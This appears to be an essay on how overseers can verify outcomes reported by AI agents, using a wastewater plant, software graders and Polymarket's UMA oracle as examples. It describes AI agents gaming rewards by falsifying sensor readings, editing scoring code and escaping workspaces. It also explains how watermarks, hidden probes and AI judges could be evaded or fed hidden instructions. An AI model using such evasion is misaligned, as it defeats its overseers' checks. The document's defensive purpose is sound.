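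Signatures also depend on keeping the key secret. If the key is on the plant's ordinary computer, an agent that controls the computer can sign anything. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its keys separate from the rest of the machine, and can prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running. Xiong and colleagues recommend using one at the source of the data for price oracles to ensure the data are authentic. This makes the program and the key much harder to tamper with, but it cannot detect whether the price itself was manipulated. At the plant, the protected chip should be inside the probe's housing, because otherwise someone could falsify readings on the wire between the probe and the chip.

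Some outcomes are published on websites. Suppose the city's program pays the bonus when the national environment agency's site shows clean water downstream, and the agent supplies a copy of the page. Ordinary web encryption lets the agent verify that the page came from the agency's site, but doesn't let it prove this to the city. The agent and the site share the keys that protect the session, so the agent could have forged the page.

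Protocols such as TLSNotary and DECO stop an agent from forging a web page it claims to have received, provided that an independent checker is honest. They split the agent's session key between the agent and the checker. The checker reveals its part only after the agent has committed to the reply it received, when it is too late to invent a different one. The protocols do not help if the figure on the real page is wrong.

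### Old readings in place of new ones

In a replay attack, someone records normal readings and plays them back later to hide a fault. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment facility and came to light in 2010. According to Satchidanandan and Kumar, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and repeated them in a loop during the attack, so the control room and the alarm software received normal values. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security researcher Ralph Langner traces the loop to an early version of Stuxnet that raised the pressure in the centrifuges.

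*Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that an attacker can replay old readings without knowing in detail how the system works, and lists timestamps as one defence. But a timestamp helps only if the attacker replaces the readings after the equipment has stamped and signed them. If the attacker replaces them earlier, the old readings receive a new time and a valid signature.

Statistical checks do not help much either. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) show in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* that when a system is running steadily, replayed readings have exactly the same statistics as current ones. Last spring's readings at the plant look natural because they came from the real probes in the outfall.

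### Physical watermarking

The operator can detect replayed readings by adding small secret variations to the plant's inputs and checking whether the readings respond to them. Replayed readings fail this check because they contain responses to earlier variations. Engineers call this technique physical or dynamic watermarking.

The research usually assumes that the controller can be trusted and the sensor cannot. At the wastewater plant, the agent is the controller, so it must not add the variations itself. The city could fit its own device to the methanol pump. The agent would order a dose, and the device would raise or lower it slightly according to a secret random sequence.

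Let *y* be the difference between a nitrate reading and its usual level, and let *φ* be the difference that the secret variations should produce. Let *W* be the variance of the ordinary noise and *U* the variance of *φ*. For a single sensor, the test statistic that Liu and colleagues use simplifies to

*g* = (*y* − *φ*)²/*W* − *y*²/(*W* + *U*).

The first term is small if the reading follows the secret variations. The second adjusts for readings that are unusually high or low regardless of those variations. The operator raises an alarm when *g* exceeds a chosen threshold.

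Suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L and the secret variations typically move nitrate by 0.25, so that *W* = 0.25 and *U* = 0.0625. For simplicity, assume each variation affects only the next hourly reading. One hour the city expects a rise of 0.4. A genuine reading might be 0.5 above the usual level, which gives *g* = −0.76, while a replayed reading might be 0.3 below it, which gives *g* = 1.67.

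The value of *g* from a single hour can easily be misleading, so the city should average *g* over many readings. The average tends towards 0 for genuine readings and towards 2*U*/*W*, here 0.5, for replayed ones. With a threshold of 0.21, one day of readings would give a false alarm about 12% of the time and miss a replay about as often. A week of readings would cut both error rates to roughly 0.1%. Real nitrate levels change slowly, so the city would probably need longer to reach these error rates.

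Watermarking can also reveal the hose, because tap water does not respond to the methanol dose. Satchidanandan and Kumar use two checks that together catch more than replays. One measures the variance of the readings after subtracting the expected response, and the other measures the variance of the raw readings. With the numbers above, and assuming the noise comes from the water rather than the probes, the checks would give the following results.

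| Readings | Variance of *y* − *φ* | Variance of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| Replayed from an earlier month | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| Invented, with realistic noise but no watermark | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Treated water diluted by a hose from 14 to 6 | 0.066 | 0.057 |
| Probes recalibrated to show 65% of the true value | 0.113 | 0.132 |

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if false readings pass both checks indefinitely, their average squared distortion must be zero, even if an attacker controls every sensor. The proof assumes that the system is linear, that the operator knows how it behaves, and that the device adding the variations has not been compromised.

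A wastewater plant does not fully meet these conditions, because the incoming sewage changes from week to week and the city cannot be sure what the usual nitrate level should be. If the agent subtracted 8 from every live reading, the response to the watermark would remain intact and both variances would be correct. A signature added inside the probe would stop the agent from doing this on the plant's computer. The watermark complements the signature by exposing changes to the water itself.

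### What watermarking costs

The variations make the treatment slightly worse. In the example, they barely change the average nitrate level in the river but increase its variance by 25%, so a plant that has to keep nitrate below a limit every hour would need a larger safety margin.

Liu and colleagues use a standard formula, which penalises squared deviations in a system's outputs and inputs, to measure how much a watermark worsens control. They choose the watermark that is easiest to detect for a fixed increase in this penalty. Their two simulations allow increases of 10% and 5%, while one in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) allows 40%. If the city accepted only 10% more variance in its nitrate, it would need about 16 days of readings to match the accuracy that 25% more would give in a week.

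Another way to reduce the disturbance a watermark causes is to strengthen it only when something looks suspicious. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated robot arm that relies on a camera and has to avoid a person's moving arm. No simple equation predicts how a whole image should change in response to a small secret movement, so they train a neural network to predict a compressed version of the next images. If the images keep differing from the prediction, a separate controller brings the robot arm smoothly to a stop. That controller relies on measurements of the robot's own position and speed, which they assume the attacker cannot falsify.

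The operator also has to know how the plant normally responds. Liu and colleagues' method can learn this while the plant runs. In a simulated chemical plant, it detected a replay after about a week of learning, even though its model was too simple. But the method assumes that nobody falsifies the readings while it learns. An agent that tampered from the first day could teach the city to expect the wrong response, so the city should learn the response with its own staff and instruments before it hands over the plant.

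Even then, *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) notes that watermarking only detects an attack. It does not recover the true readings, so the city still needs another way to find out what the nitrate level was that week.

### Hidden sensors

The city could also install a probe that the agent does not know about, with its own power supply and data connection. Its readings would never affect the bonus or the agent's training. An agent that has learned to raise its score would then have no reason to falsify them, and a discrepancy between the hidden probe and the others would be good evidence of tampering.

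Suppose a probe could hang in any of ten places, and the city secretly picks two at random. If the agent runs tap water past six of the ten, the chance that both hidden probes are among those six is

6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3.

The city therefore catches the agent two times out of three. To be safe, the agent would have to cover all ten places.

One objection to hidden sensors is that a capable agent may work out that they exist. It might find a purchase order, notice an extra cable in a maintenance photo, or know that the city has hidden probes at other plants. It does not need to know where they are, because it can act as if there were one in every possible place. It might also behave honestly until it finds a way to falsify everything at once.

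The city can hide probes from the agent because it controls much of the information that reaches it. For example, it can install them after training has finished and keep the invoices out of the agent's files. The agent is unlikely to plan for a particular sensor that has left no trace in its data. It is harder to hide the possibility that a sensor exists than to hide its location, since any model trained on a lot of human writing has learned that people hide cameras. Still, an agent that suspects a hidden probe in every possible place needs ten hoses instead of one, and more of the crew may ask questions.

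It is also hard to act on a hidden reading without revealing it. If the city withholds a bonus soon after the hidden probe gives a conflicting reading, the agent may guess why. A developer who keeps adjusting the agent until the conflicts stop may end up with one that produces misleading readings on the hidden probe too. The city could move the probes after each use and reserve at least one solely for deciding whether to keep using the agent. Surprise inspections have a similar advantage, but only their timing has to stay secret.

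### Graders for software

For software, the sensor is usually a test program, and it often runs on the machine where the agent works. A simple protection is to copy the test files onto that machine only after the agent has finished, just before grading. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tests for agents that work through a command line, describes a system that does this. The agent then cannot read or edit the test files while it works, but it may still be able to alter other programs on the machine that the tests rely on.

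The grader can also run under a separate account whose files the agent cannot change. The guide acknowledges that full administrator rights make cheating easier, but it still recommends unrestricted access because otherwise the agent wastes time on permission problems that nobody wants to measure. Grading on a second machine would avoid this trade-off. The agent could have full rights on its own machine, and only the finished work would move to a clean one for testing.

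The guide also suggests that before anyone relies on a set of tasks, the designer should ask an agent to cheat and see which ones it manages to break.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how well such protections work. They gave agents the task of improving machine learning programs that judge credit risk, recognise images and classify the sentiment of sentences. An agent could dishonestly raise its reported score by editing the code that calculates it, or by letting the program train on the test answers. Atinafu and Cohen first used scripted attacks to try both methods.

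| Protection | Attacks on the scoring code that succeeded | Attempts to train on test answers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score recalculated with clean code kept outside the workspace | 0% | 100% |
| Test answers blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one of the two attacks and had no effect on the other. The results were the same for both language models tested, with 120 runs for each combination of model and protection.

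When agents were asked only to improve the score, with no attack suggested, they tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs and never tried to reach the test answers. Recalculating the score with clean outside code reduced successful attacks from 50% of runs to zero, but increased the typical running time by about 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together increased it by about 2%.

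The 50% figure may overstate deliberate tampering, because Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit that changed how the program calculated or reported the score, and some of those edits may have been clumsy programming. The rate may also differ for current agents, which are far more capable than the two small open models they used, TinyLlama and a Qwen model from 2024. The result for the protection is more likely to hold for current agents, because an agent's edits to its own copy cannot affect a score that comes from a different copy.

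That is true only if the agent cannot reach the other copy. Atinafu and Cohen did not test agents that break out of their workspace, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. The clean machine should therefore have no network connection to the agent's machine except a narrow route for delivering the finished work.

The city can use the same approach for its payment program. It could store the signed readings where nobody can overwrite them, and have a second office recalculate the monthly average on its own computer. This would reveal a lowered fault cut-off or an edited payment record, but not a mistake in a rule that both offices use.

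### When the grader itself is wrong

A grader can give false results even if nobody attacks it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a defect in the checker of τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents deal with customers by changing records in a database. The checker compares the agent's final database with the one a correct solution would produce. To create the correct version, it resets the database and carries out the correct solution, but it never restores the agent's version.

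The checker records the agent's result before the reset, so its verdict is still right and τ-bench's own scores are unaffected. But Chen's software scored each run separately after it had ended, when the database already contained the correct solution. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything would therefore pass the database check.

To correct the scores, Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 runs on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, so 1,244 runs had been false positives without any tampering. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third of four models and Qwen3.7-Plus rose to first, although the top two models in each ranking were too close to separate.

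Chen proposes eight checks for graders. Five look for side effects, for example by scoring the same run twice and confirming that the verdict and the database stay the same. The other three test the grader on cases with known answers. It must fail a run that achieves nothing, and it must pass both a correct solution and an answer with an accepted alternative spelling. When Chen planted defects, the checks caught 54 of the 57 that measurably changed the grader's behaviour. They missed the same defect in three different settings, where the grader concealed its internal errors. Chen could not apply the method to a second benchmark, so other graders may need different checks.

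The wastewater plant can use known answers too. Once a month, a city technician could dip the probes in a solution containing exactly 14 mg/L of nitrate, then in one containing 6, and run both sets of readings through a test copy of the payment program. The program must report a failed month for the first set and a compliant month for the second. If someone had lowered the fault cut-off to 10, the program would drop the readings of 14 from the average, and the technician would know something was wrong.

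## Settling a disputed outcome by bonds, challenges and votes

A sound grader can apply a rule to a number, but some outcomes require judgement. For example, the plant's contract might excuse months of "exceptional rainfall", or a firm might pay an agent for each customer complaint it "resolves". People will disagree about what these words cover even when every sensor works. The city leaves its disputes to one engineer, who may be too busy to investigate or too close to the operator to be impartial.

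An optimistic oracle accepts a claim about the world unless someone challenges it. Only challenged claims need a judgement, so nobody has to be paid to examine every claim. UMA, a blockchain protocol, runs the optimistic oracle that settles most bets on Polymarket.

### Claim, wait, challenge

Whoever needs an answer posts a question, the rules for answering it, a reward and the size of the bond. A proposer then gives an answer and posts the bond, which they forfeit if the answer turns out to be wrong. During a waiting period, anyone who disagrees can dispute the answer by posting their own bond. If nobody does, the oracle treats the answer as correct, returns the bond and pays the reward. UMA says it settles 99.8% of requests this way.

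A disputed answer goes to a vote among people who have staked UMA's token, meaning that they have locked it up as a deposit. On Polymarket, however, the first dispute only opens a new round with a new proposal, and the question goes to a vote if someone disputes that proposal too. The terms below come from Polymarket's current rules, UMA's explanation of its oracle and UMA's *FAQs*.

| Term | Current setting |
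|---|---|
| Bond for a proposal or dispute on Polymarket | Typically $750 |
| Time to dispute | 2 hours |
| Debate before a vote | 24–48 hours |
| Voting | 24 hours to submit a secret vote, then 24 hours to reveal it |
| Votes needed | 65% of all staked tokens for one answer, and at least 5 million tokens voting |
| If no answer gets enough votes | The question moves to the next voting round |
| Penalty for a wrong or missed vote | 0.1% of the voter's stake |
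| Wait to withdraw staked tokens | One week |
| Total time for a disputed market | 4–6 days |

### When a challenge pays

A disputer who wins gets their own bond back plus half of the proposer's. A disputer who loses forfeits the whole bond. If the bond is *b* and the disputer has a probability *p* of winning the vote, disputing pays on average when

*p* × *b*/2 > (1 − *p*) × *b*,

which simplifies to *p* > 2/3. On Polymarket the disputer stands to gain $375 or lose $750, so anyone less than two-thirds confident should leave the answer alone.

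Investigating also costs something. If it costs *c*, the threshold rises to

2/3 + 2*c*/(3*b*).

With a $750 bond and $50 of work, a disputer needs a 71% chance of winning to break even. If the work costs $375 or more, a dispute isn't profitable even for someone who is certain to win.

The winner's share can change. OpenZeppelin (2023), a firm that audits blockchain software, notes that the owner of one UMA contract chooses how much of the loser's bond the protocol keeps. If the winner took all of it, the threshold would fall to one half. But someone who wanted to delay a result could then dispute their own proposal from a second account and get both bonds back. When the protocol keeps half of the loser's bond, each such dispute costs them $375.

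The calculation is very different for people with money on the outcome. A bettor who will lose $10,000 if an answer stands should dispute it if their chance of winning is above 6.7%, so a $750 bond barely discourages them from challenging a correct answer. The bond also does little to stop false proposals. If a false answer would earn the proposer $50,000, a 1.5% chance of it being accepted is enough to make proposing it worthwhile.

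In all these calculations, *p* is the chance of winning the vote, not the chance of being right. Someone who knows that the river was dirty, but expects the voters to call it clean, would lose money by disputing.

### Paying voters to agree

UMA rewards voters for matching the majority because it has no way to check which answer is right apart from the vote. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate with that person. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected others to choose it. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point. In a vote about a fact, the truth should be the Schelling point, since everyone can look it up and expects everyone else to do the same.

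The secret ballot keeps voters from copying each other, but they can still announce their votes. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. When a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" vote on Discord, the market-implied chance of a "Yes" outcome rose as high as 96.5%. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and "No" won. Some of them may have found Polymarket's reasoning convincing, but voters who cared only about being in the majority would also have switched.

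Voters can also choose the factually wrong outcome by a large majority. In June 2026, Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and 31. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy would sell any by May 31, and it told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to "No". That may be a defensible reading of the market's rules, but an overseer who wanted to know whether the sale took place would have got the wrong answer.

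### A bribe that costs nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to corrupt this kind of vote at almost no cost. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

Suppose the wastewater plant did not comply in June, and 1,000 people vote on whether it did. Each voter who matches the majority receives a reward *P* of $10, and the others receive nothing.

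| Your vote | Most others vote "failed" | Most others vote "compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | $10 | $0 |
| "Compliant" | $0 | $10 |

If you expect the other voters to tell the truth, you should too. The plant's operator then promises to pay $11 to everyone who votes "compliant", but only if "failed" wins.

| Your vote | Most others vote "failed" | Most others vote "compliant" |
|---|---|---|
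| "Failed" | $10 | $0 |
| "Compliant" | $11 | $10 |

Voting "compliant" now pays more however the others vote. If every voter chooses the higher payment, "compliant" wins and the operator owes nothing. In general, the bribe is *P* + ε, where ε (epsilon) is any small amount.

The voters have to believe the promise, so the operator would lock the money in a blockchain contract that pays automatically. The operator would need to lock up less than $5,500, because at most 499 people can vote "compliant" and still lose. The voters don't need to expect the attack to succeed, because the bribe compensates them if it fails.

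More conventional bribes cost the attacker money when the attack succeeds. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, analyse two of them for blockchains whose participants stake tokens. One pays anyone who follows the attacker's instructions, and the other pays only if the attack succeeds. Buterin's bribe is cheap because it pays only if the attack fails.

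Buterin also explains why such schemes might survive anyway. In theory, an attacker could offer similar bribes to the people who maintain Bitcoin's records, yet Bitcoin has kept working. Attackers may doubt they would succeed because enough participants are honest regardless of the money.

### Deposits, appeals and splitting the token

The simplest defence is a deposit *D* that voters lose if they are in the minority. The bribe must then exceed *P* + *D*. With a $500 deposit, the operator has to promise each voter $511 and lock up about $255,000. A successful attack would still cost the operator nothing, but fewer people could afford to attempt it. Buterin recommends taking more of the deposit when the vote is close, and all of it when the vote is almost evenly split.

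UMA's penalty is much smaller. At 51 cents a token, the price Devor gives, a voter with 10,000 tokens has $5,100 at stake and loses $5.10 for a wrong vote. UMA acknowledges in its FAQs that its main protection is that a corrupt result would reduce the value of the voters' own tokens.

That protection is weaker when there are many small voters. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows this for the miners who maintain some blockchains. One miner's decision hardly changes whether an attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on other people. The same reasoning applies to token votes. Suppose 2,000 voters hold 10,000 tokens each, and a corrupt result would halve the price. Together they would lose $5.1 million, or $2,550 each. But if one person's vote changes the chance of corruption by only one percentage point, that person can expect to lose only $25.50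 by voting falsely, plus the $5.10 penalty. The attacker could bribe the necessary 1,300 voters for about $40,000. A few large holders would each have more to lose and more influence over the result, but an attacker would also have fewer people to persuade.

Someone who would lose from a false result can also bribe the voters. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even a plain vote may have some resistance to bribery for this reason. In the example, the city could promise $11 to anyone who votes "failed" if "compliant" wins. Each voter would then do best by ending up in the minority, and whichever result won, one of the bribers would owe money to the voters who had opposed it. The attack would no longer be free, but there would be little reason to expect the truth to win.

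Another approach is to let a later vote decide who was right in an earlier one. An attacker then has to corrupt the later votes as well. Buterin points out that the attacker could do this by paying to corrupt just one vote far in the future, since voters who expected it would have a reason to go along with the attack now.

Kleros, an online court on Ethereum, uses appeals in a similar way. It draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, with better odds for larger stakes. Jurors who voted against the final ruling lose part of their stake to those who voted for it. Either side can pay for an appeal, and each appeal roughly doubles the number of jurors. The table shows how often an attacker would get a majority of the jury.

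| Jurors | Attacker holds 25% of the staked tokens | Attacker holds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 64.8% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 78.7% |

Appeals are a good defence against an attacker who holds a minority of the tokens, but they help an attacker who holds a majority. An attacker can also still bribe the jurors once the court has drawn them, though each appeal increases the number of people to bribe.

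*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes the underlying problem, which is that an attacker large enough to succeed pays nothing and honest participants gain by joining the attack. Augur, an older prediction market, tried to solve this by not always letting the majority decide the final result. Anyone can challenge a result by staking Augur's token on a different one, and each challenge has to bring the stake on its answer to twice the stake on all the others. If the first reporter stakes $1,000, successive challengers must add $2,000, $3,000, $6,000, $12,000 and so on. The winners share the losing stakes, a return of up to 50%, so the break-even confidence is again at least two-thirds.

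If a single challenge reaches 2.5% of all the tokens, Augur splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer. Holders have to move their tokens into one version and cannot move them back. Traders should prefer the version with the true answer, so tokens in the others should become nearly worthless. A briber would have to pay holders for the whole value of their tokens instead of a small penalty. But the version with the most tokens determines how existing bets are settled, so an attacker who can afford to lose a majority of the tokens can still take that money. A split also disrupts every other market on the platform, so it is suited to rare emergencies.

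### What corrupting the vote has to cost

A vote, like a sensor, passes the profitability test only if corrupting it costs more than an attacker could win from all the bets that depend on it.

Under UMA's own rule, an attacker would need 65% of the staked tokens, although UMA argues in its FAQs that the attacker would need 65% of all tokens. Devor reports that the whole supply was worth roughly $46 million in May 2026, so 65% of it would cost about $30 million. If holders had staked 20 million tokens, 65% of those would be 13 million, worth $6.6 million at 51 cents each. The attacker could recover some of that money by selling the tokens afterwards. UMA expects the price to fall during the one-week wait before the attacker can sell, but if it halved, the loss would be $3.3 million. These estimates leave out the price rise that such a large purchase would cause, and they assume that current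 holders would sell. Blocking a result would cost less, because anyone with more than 35% of the staked tokens can keep every answer below the 65% threshold.

Much larger amounts depend on these votes. The Strategy market had over $60 million in trades, and *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, because it counts the same money each time it changes hands, but $3.3 million is only 5.5% of $60 million. The attacker could also use the same tokens in several votes at once, so the gains from all the open disputes have to be added together. UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket markets in March 2026, about eleven a day.

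### The Ukraine minerals market

The best-known alleged attack took place in March 2025. Polymarket users had bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, trading about $7 million, according to *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. UMA's voters settled the question as "Yes", although no deal existed at the time. News reports said that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, and many traders called it an attack.

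UMA's supporters denied this and pointed out that the winning bettors had gained little. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, saying the market had not failed. Devor notes that in another case Polymarket disagreed with a UMA vote and refunded traders.

The small winnings are decent evidence against a planned attack for profit. The holder's 25% was far short of 65%, so other voters must have chosen "Yes" too. They may have misread the rules or coordinated in private. A simpler possibility is that they expected the very large holder to choose "Yes" and others to follow. Voters who expect this also expect to lose money by voting "No", so such a vote can go wrong without anyone offering a bribe.

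Later reports differ on how often voters have bets on the disputes they decide. Devor describes a random sample of 50 disputed markets, 36 of which included voters with active bets. All of those voters voted in line with their bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that only about one in five disputes included a voter with a stake. The two analyses may have covered different periods or linked voters to bets in different ways. The Journal also found that in most disputes the ten largest wallets held over half the voting power.

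Voting the same way as one's bet does not prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is "No" will naturally bet and vote "No". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes did not change any outcome. But in chat logs seen by DL News, a token holder said that prominent bettors often ask for votes that match their bets. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit that alleges the whole process is open to manipulation.

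One voter who regularly had bets on the markets he voted on defended the practice to the Journal by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He was right about expertise, since people rarely study an obscure question unless they have money on it. Courts handle such conflicts of interest by letting the interested parties present evidence and having someone else decide.

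### Restricting who may propose

UMA's main change after the Ukraine vote was to restrict who can propose outcomes. In August 2025 its token holders approved a new contract that accepts proposals only from addresses on a whitelist, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports. Polymarket decides which markets use the whitelist, and its rules page still says that anyone can propose.

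The first whitelist of proposers had 40 addresses. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* gives their accuracy over the previous three months as 99.7%, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. By November the list had grown to 177 addresses. UMA now requires anyone joining to have made at least five proposals in six months and to have an accuracy above 95%.

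More accurate proposers may leave less for independent checkers to earn. A checker who looked at every proposal and won $375 for each error would make an average of $53 per proposal if proposers were 85.8% accurate, but only $1.13 if they were 99.7% accurate. Few people can check a claim properly for $1.13. Bettors will still watch the markets where they have money, but a false answer in a quiet market may become less likely to be challenged. According to Polymarket Guide, one critic of the list complained that the real problem was the checking of proposals and that most of the approved addresses were bots.

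The list also did not apply to the voters, who were responsible for the Ukraine result. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the proposal that introduced the contract, specified that disputes would still go to UMA's stakers.

Polymarket's newer contracts rely on trusted people in other places too. According to OpenZeppelin's (2026) audit of the software that connects them to UMA, a market gets its result only when a trusted "resolver" settles the question, and the software sets no limit on how long that can take. If the process gets stuck, an administrator or arbitrator at Polymarket can decide the result. The token vote is still in use, though. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that in December 2026 a market on bitcoin wallets thought to belong to the currency's inventor was in final review after two challenges.

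### Bonds and challenges at the plant

The city could borrow the first half of this design. Each month the plant's operator would claim that the water was compliant and post a bond, and the city would pay the $50,000 unless someone challenged the claim. The operator has to post the bond because the agent has no money of its own. The risk of losing the bond will influence the agent only if the developer counts the loss in the agent's reward.

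Suppose a false claim escapes challenge with probability *u*, and that every challenge leads to the right decision. A false claim loses money on average if the bond exceeds

$50,000 × *u*/(1 − *u*).

If one false claim in ten escapes, a bond of about $5,600 is enough. If half escape, the bond has to exceed $50,000.

So the city needs people willing and able to challenge. The city itself has $50,000 at stake. Anglers and residents downstream care about the river, but few could match a bond of that size or would risk it at two-to-one odds. The city could instead let anyone request a laboratory test for a few hundred dollars and refund the fee if the claim proves false. The rival contractor would also use this right, which would help expose false claims and cause only a moderate nuisance when the claim is true.

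Challengers also need evidence and enough time to examine it. A window of two hours may suit a football score, but a laboratory might need three days to report on a river sample. The window should be longer than the slowest test. The laboratory should also keep part of every weekly bottle in case of a dispute, because the river's past condition can't be sampled later. Challengers have to be able to see the sensor readings and maintenance orders from the first day of the window.

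Software agents raise the opposite problem, because they may make thousands of small claims a day. If each claim carries a $10 bond and takes $3 of work to check, a checker who earns money only from bonds makes a profit only when more than 60% of the claims are false. The overseer can pay checkers directly, or insert some deliberately false claims and reward checkers for finding them, so that they earn something even when the agents are honest.

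A token vote is probably the wrong way to decide a challenge at the plant. Such a vote suits strangers who cannot agree on a judge, but the city and the operator are already signing a contract and can name one in it. Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, settles its own disputes under rules filed with a federal regulator. The city should go further and appoint a laboratory or arbitrator that works for neither side, for a fixed fee whatever the verdict. Someone could still bribe the appointee, but the city would know whom to protect and whom to investigate.

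### When the judges are AI systems

UMA's FAQs allow bots to propose answers, dispute them and vote. UMA has also described its own AI system, the Optimistic Truth Bot. AI judges would make it much cheaper to examine thousands of small claims, and they could respond within a two-hour window. But they also weaken several assumptions behind the vote.

One assumption behind voting is that voters make separate mistakes. A thousand accounts that all ask the same model for an answer provide only one independent judgment. Paying voters to match the majority makes this problem worse. If most voters use one popular model, a voter with a better model loses money whenever the two models disagree, and so has a reason to switch to the popular one.

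An attacker with access to the model that the voters use can also try different forgeries on it in private until one works, then publish that one where the voters will look. The text might include hidden instructions to the model as well as false evidence. This is less risky than trying to fool a thousand people with a forged document, because one of them may expose it. If the checkers use the same model as the voters, nobody will challenge the result.

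Secret ballots are also less reliable when the voters are AI agents. Copies of one model may choose the same answer without communicating. Supposedly isolated agents have also sometimes found ways to communicate, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. If some voters are copies of the agent whose work is in dispute, they may share whatever made that agent misreport the result.

It is hard to predict how AI voters would respond to bribes. Buterin's best explanation for why these votes work is that some people are honest even when it costs them money. An AI system instructed to earn as much as possible might not be honest in this way, and it would work out the *P* + ε table correctly every time. But an overseer can run a model that has no account to receive a bribe and earns nothing for agreeing with the other voters. A briber would then have to pay whoever controls the model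 or writes its instructions.

If the city wants AI judges for routine challenges, it should choose models from different developers, keep the choice secret until all the evidence has been submitted, and exclude the model that runs the plant. It can also include old cases with known answers, such as a month when the laboratory measured 14 mg/L, and stop using any model that classifies such a month as compliant. A person should decide appeals using the laboratory's sealed sample rather than the judges' summary of it.

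## Detecting a false reading after the fact

If the agent gets past every lock, signature and comparison, the city might receive a month of readings averaging 6 mg/L while the water entering the river is at 14 mg/L. The city can still check whether the usual consequences of clean water followed. If it has an AI model that can interpret the plant's records better than any engineer, it can also try to extract what the model has inferred from them.

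### Following the water downstream

If the plant really lowers its nitrate from 14 to 6 mg/L, nitrate in the river downstream will fall too, but it won't if the agent only runs a hose past the probes. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) builds a statistical method on this difference. The method gives each quantity a true value and a recorded value. A measurement anomaly changes only the recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the true value, which can then affect everything that depends on it.

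To use the method, the city needs a diagram of causes and effects:

methanol dose → nitrate at the outfall → nitrate downstream.

If the plant again supplies a tenth of the river's flow, the nitrate level downstream should be 3.2 mg/L if the level at the outfall is 14 mg/L, and 2.4 mg/L if it is 6 mg/L. The methanol dose was low this month, so the city expects about 14 mg/L at the outfall.

| Outfall probes | Downstream station | Simplest explanation |
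|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.2 | Treatment went badly and every reading is true |
| 6 | 3.2 | The probes' readings are false |
| 6 | 2.4 | Treatment worked better than the dose predicts |
| 14 | 2.4 | The station's reading is false, or something removed nitrate from the river |

Readings of 6 and 3.2 could both be true only if the treatment worked far better than expected and some other source added nitrate to the river in the same month. Suhr and colleagues assume that anomalies are rare and independent, so their method selects the explanation that needs fewer of them. If each kind of anomaly occurs in one month out of a hundred, a single false reading is about a hundred times as likely as the other two anomalies occurring together.

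The last row has two explanations because nothing in the diagram depends on the nitrate downstream. Suhr and colleagues show that at the end of a causal chain, no amount of data can distinguish a false reading from a real change. A city that measures only at the outfall has this problem with its probes, so it also needs to measure at least one thing that the outfall water affects.

An intelligent agent can exploit the assumption that anomalies are independent. If it falsifies the station as well as the probes, the readings become 6 and 2.4, and the method will indicate that the treatment improved. The agent therefore must not be able to tamper with the station. A constant calibration error matters less, because the city can compare the station with its own past readings. A station that always reads 0.5 too high would still show a drop of 0.8 if the nitrate at the outfall really fell from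 14 to 6.

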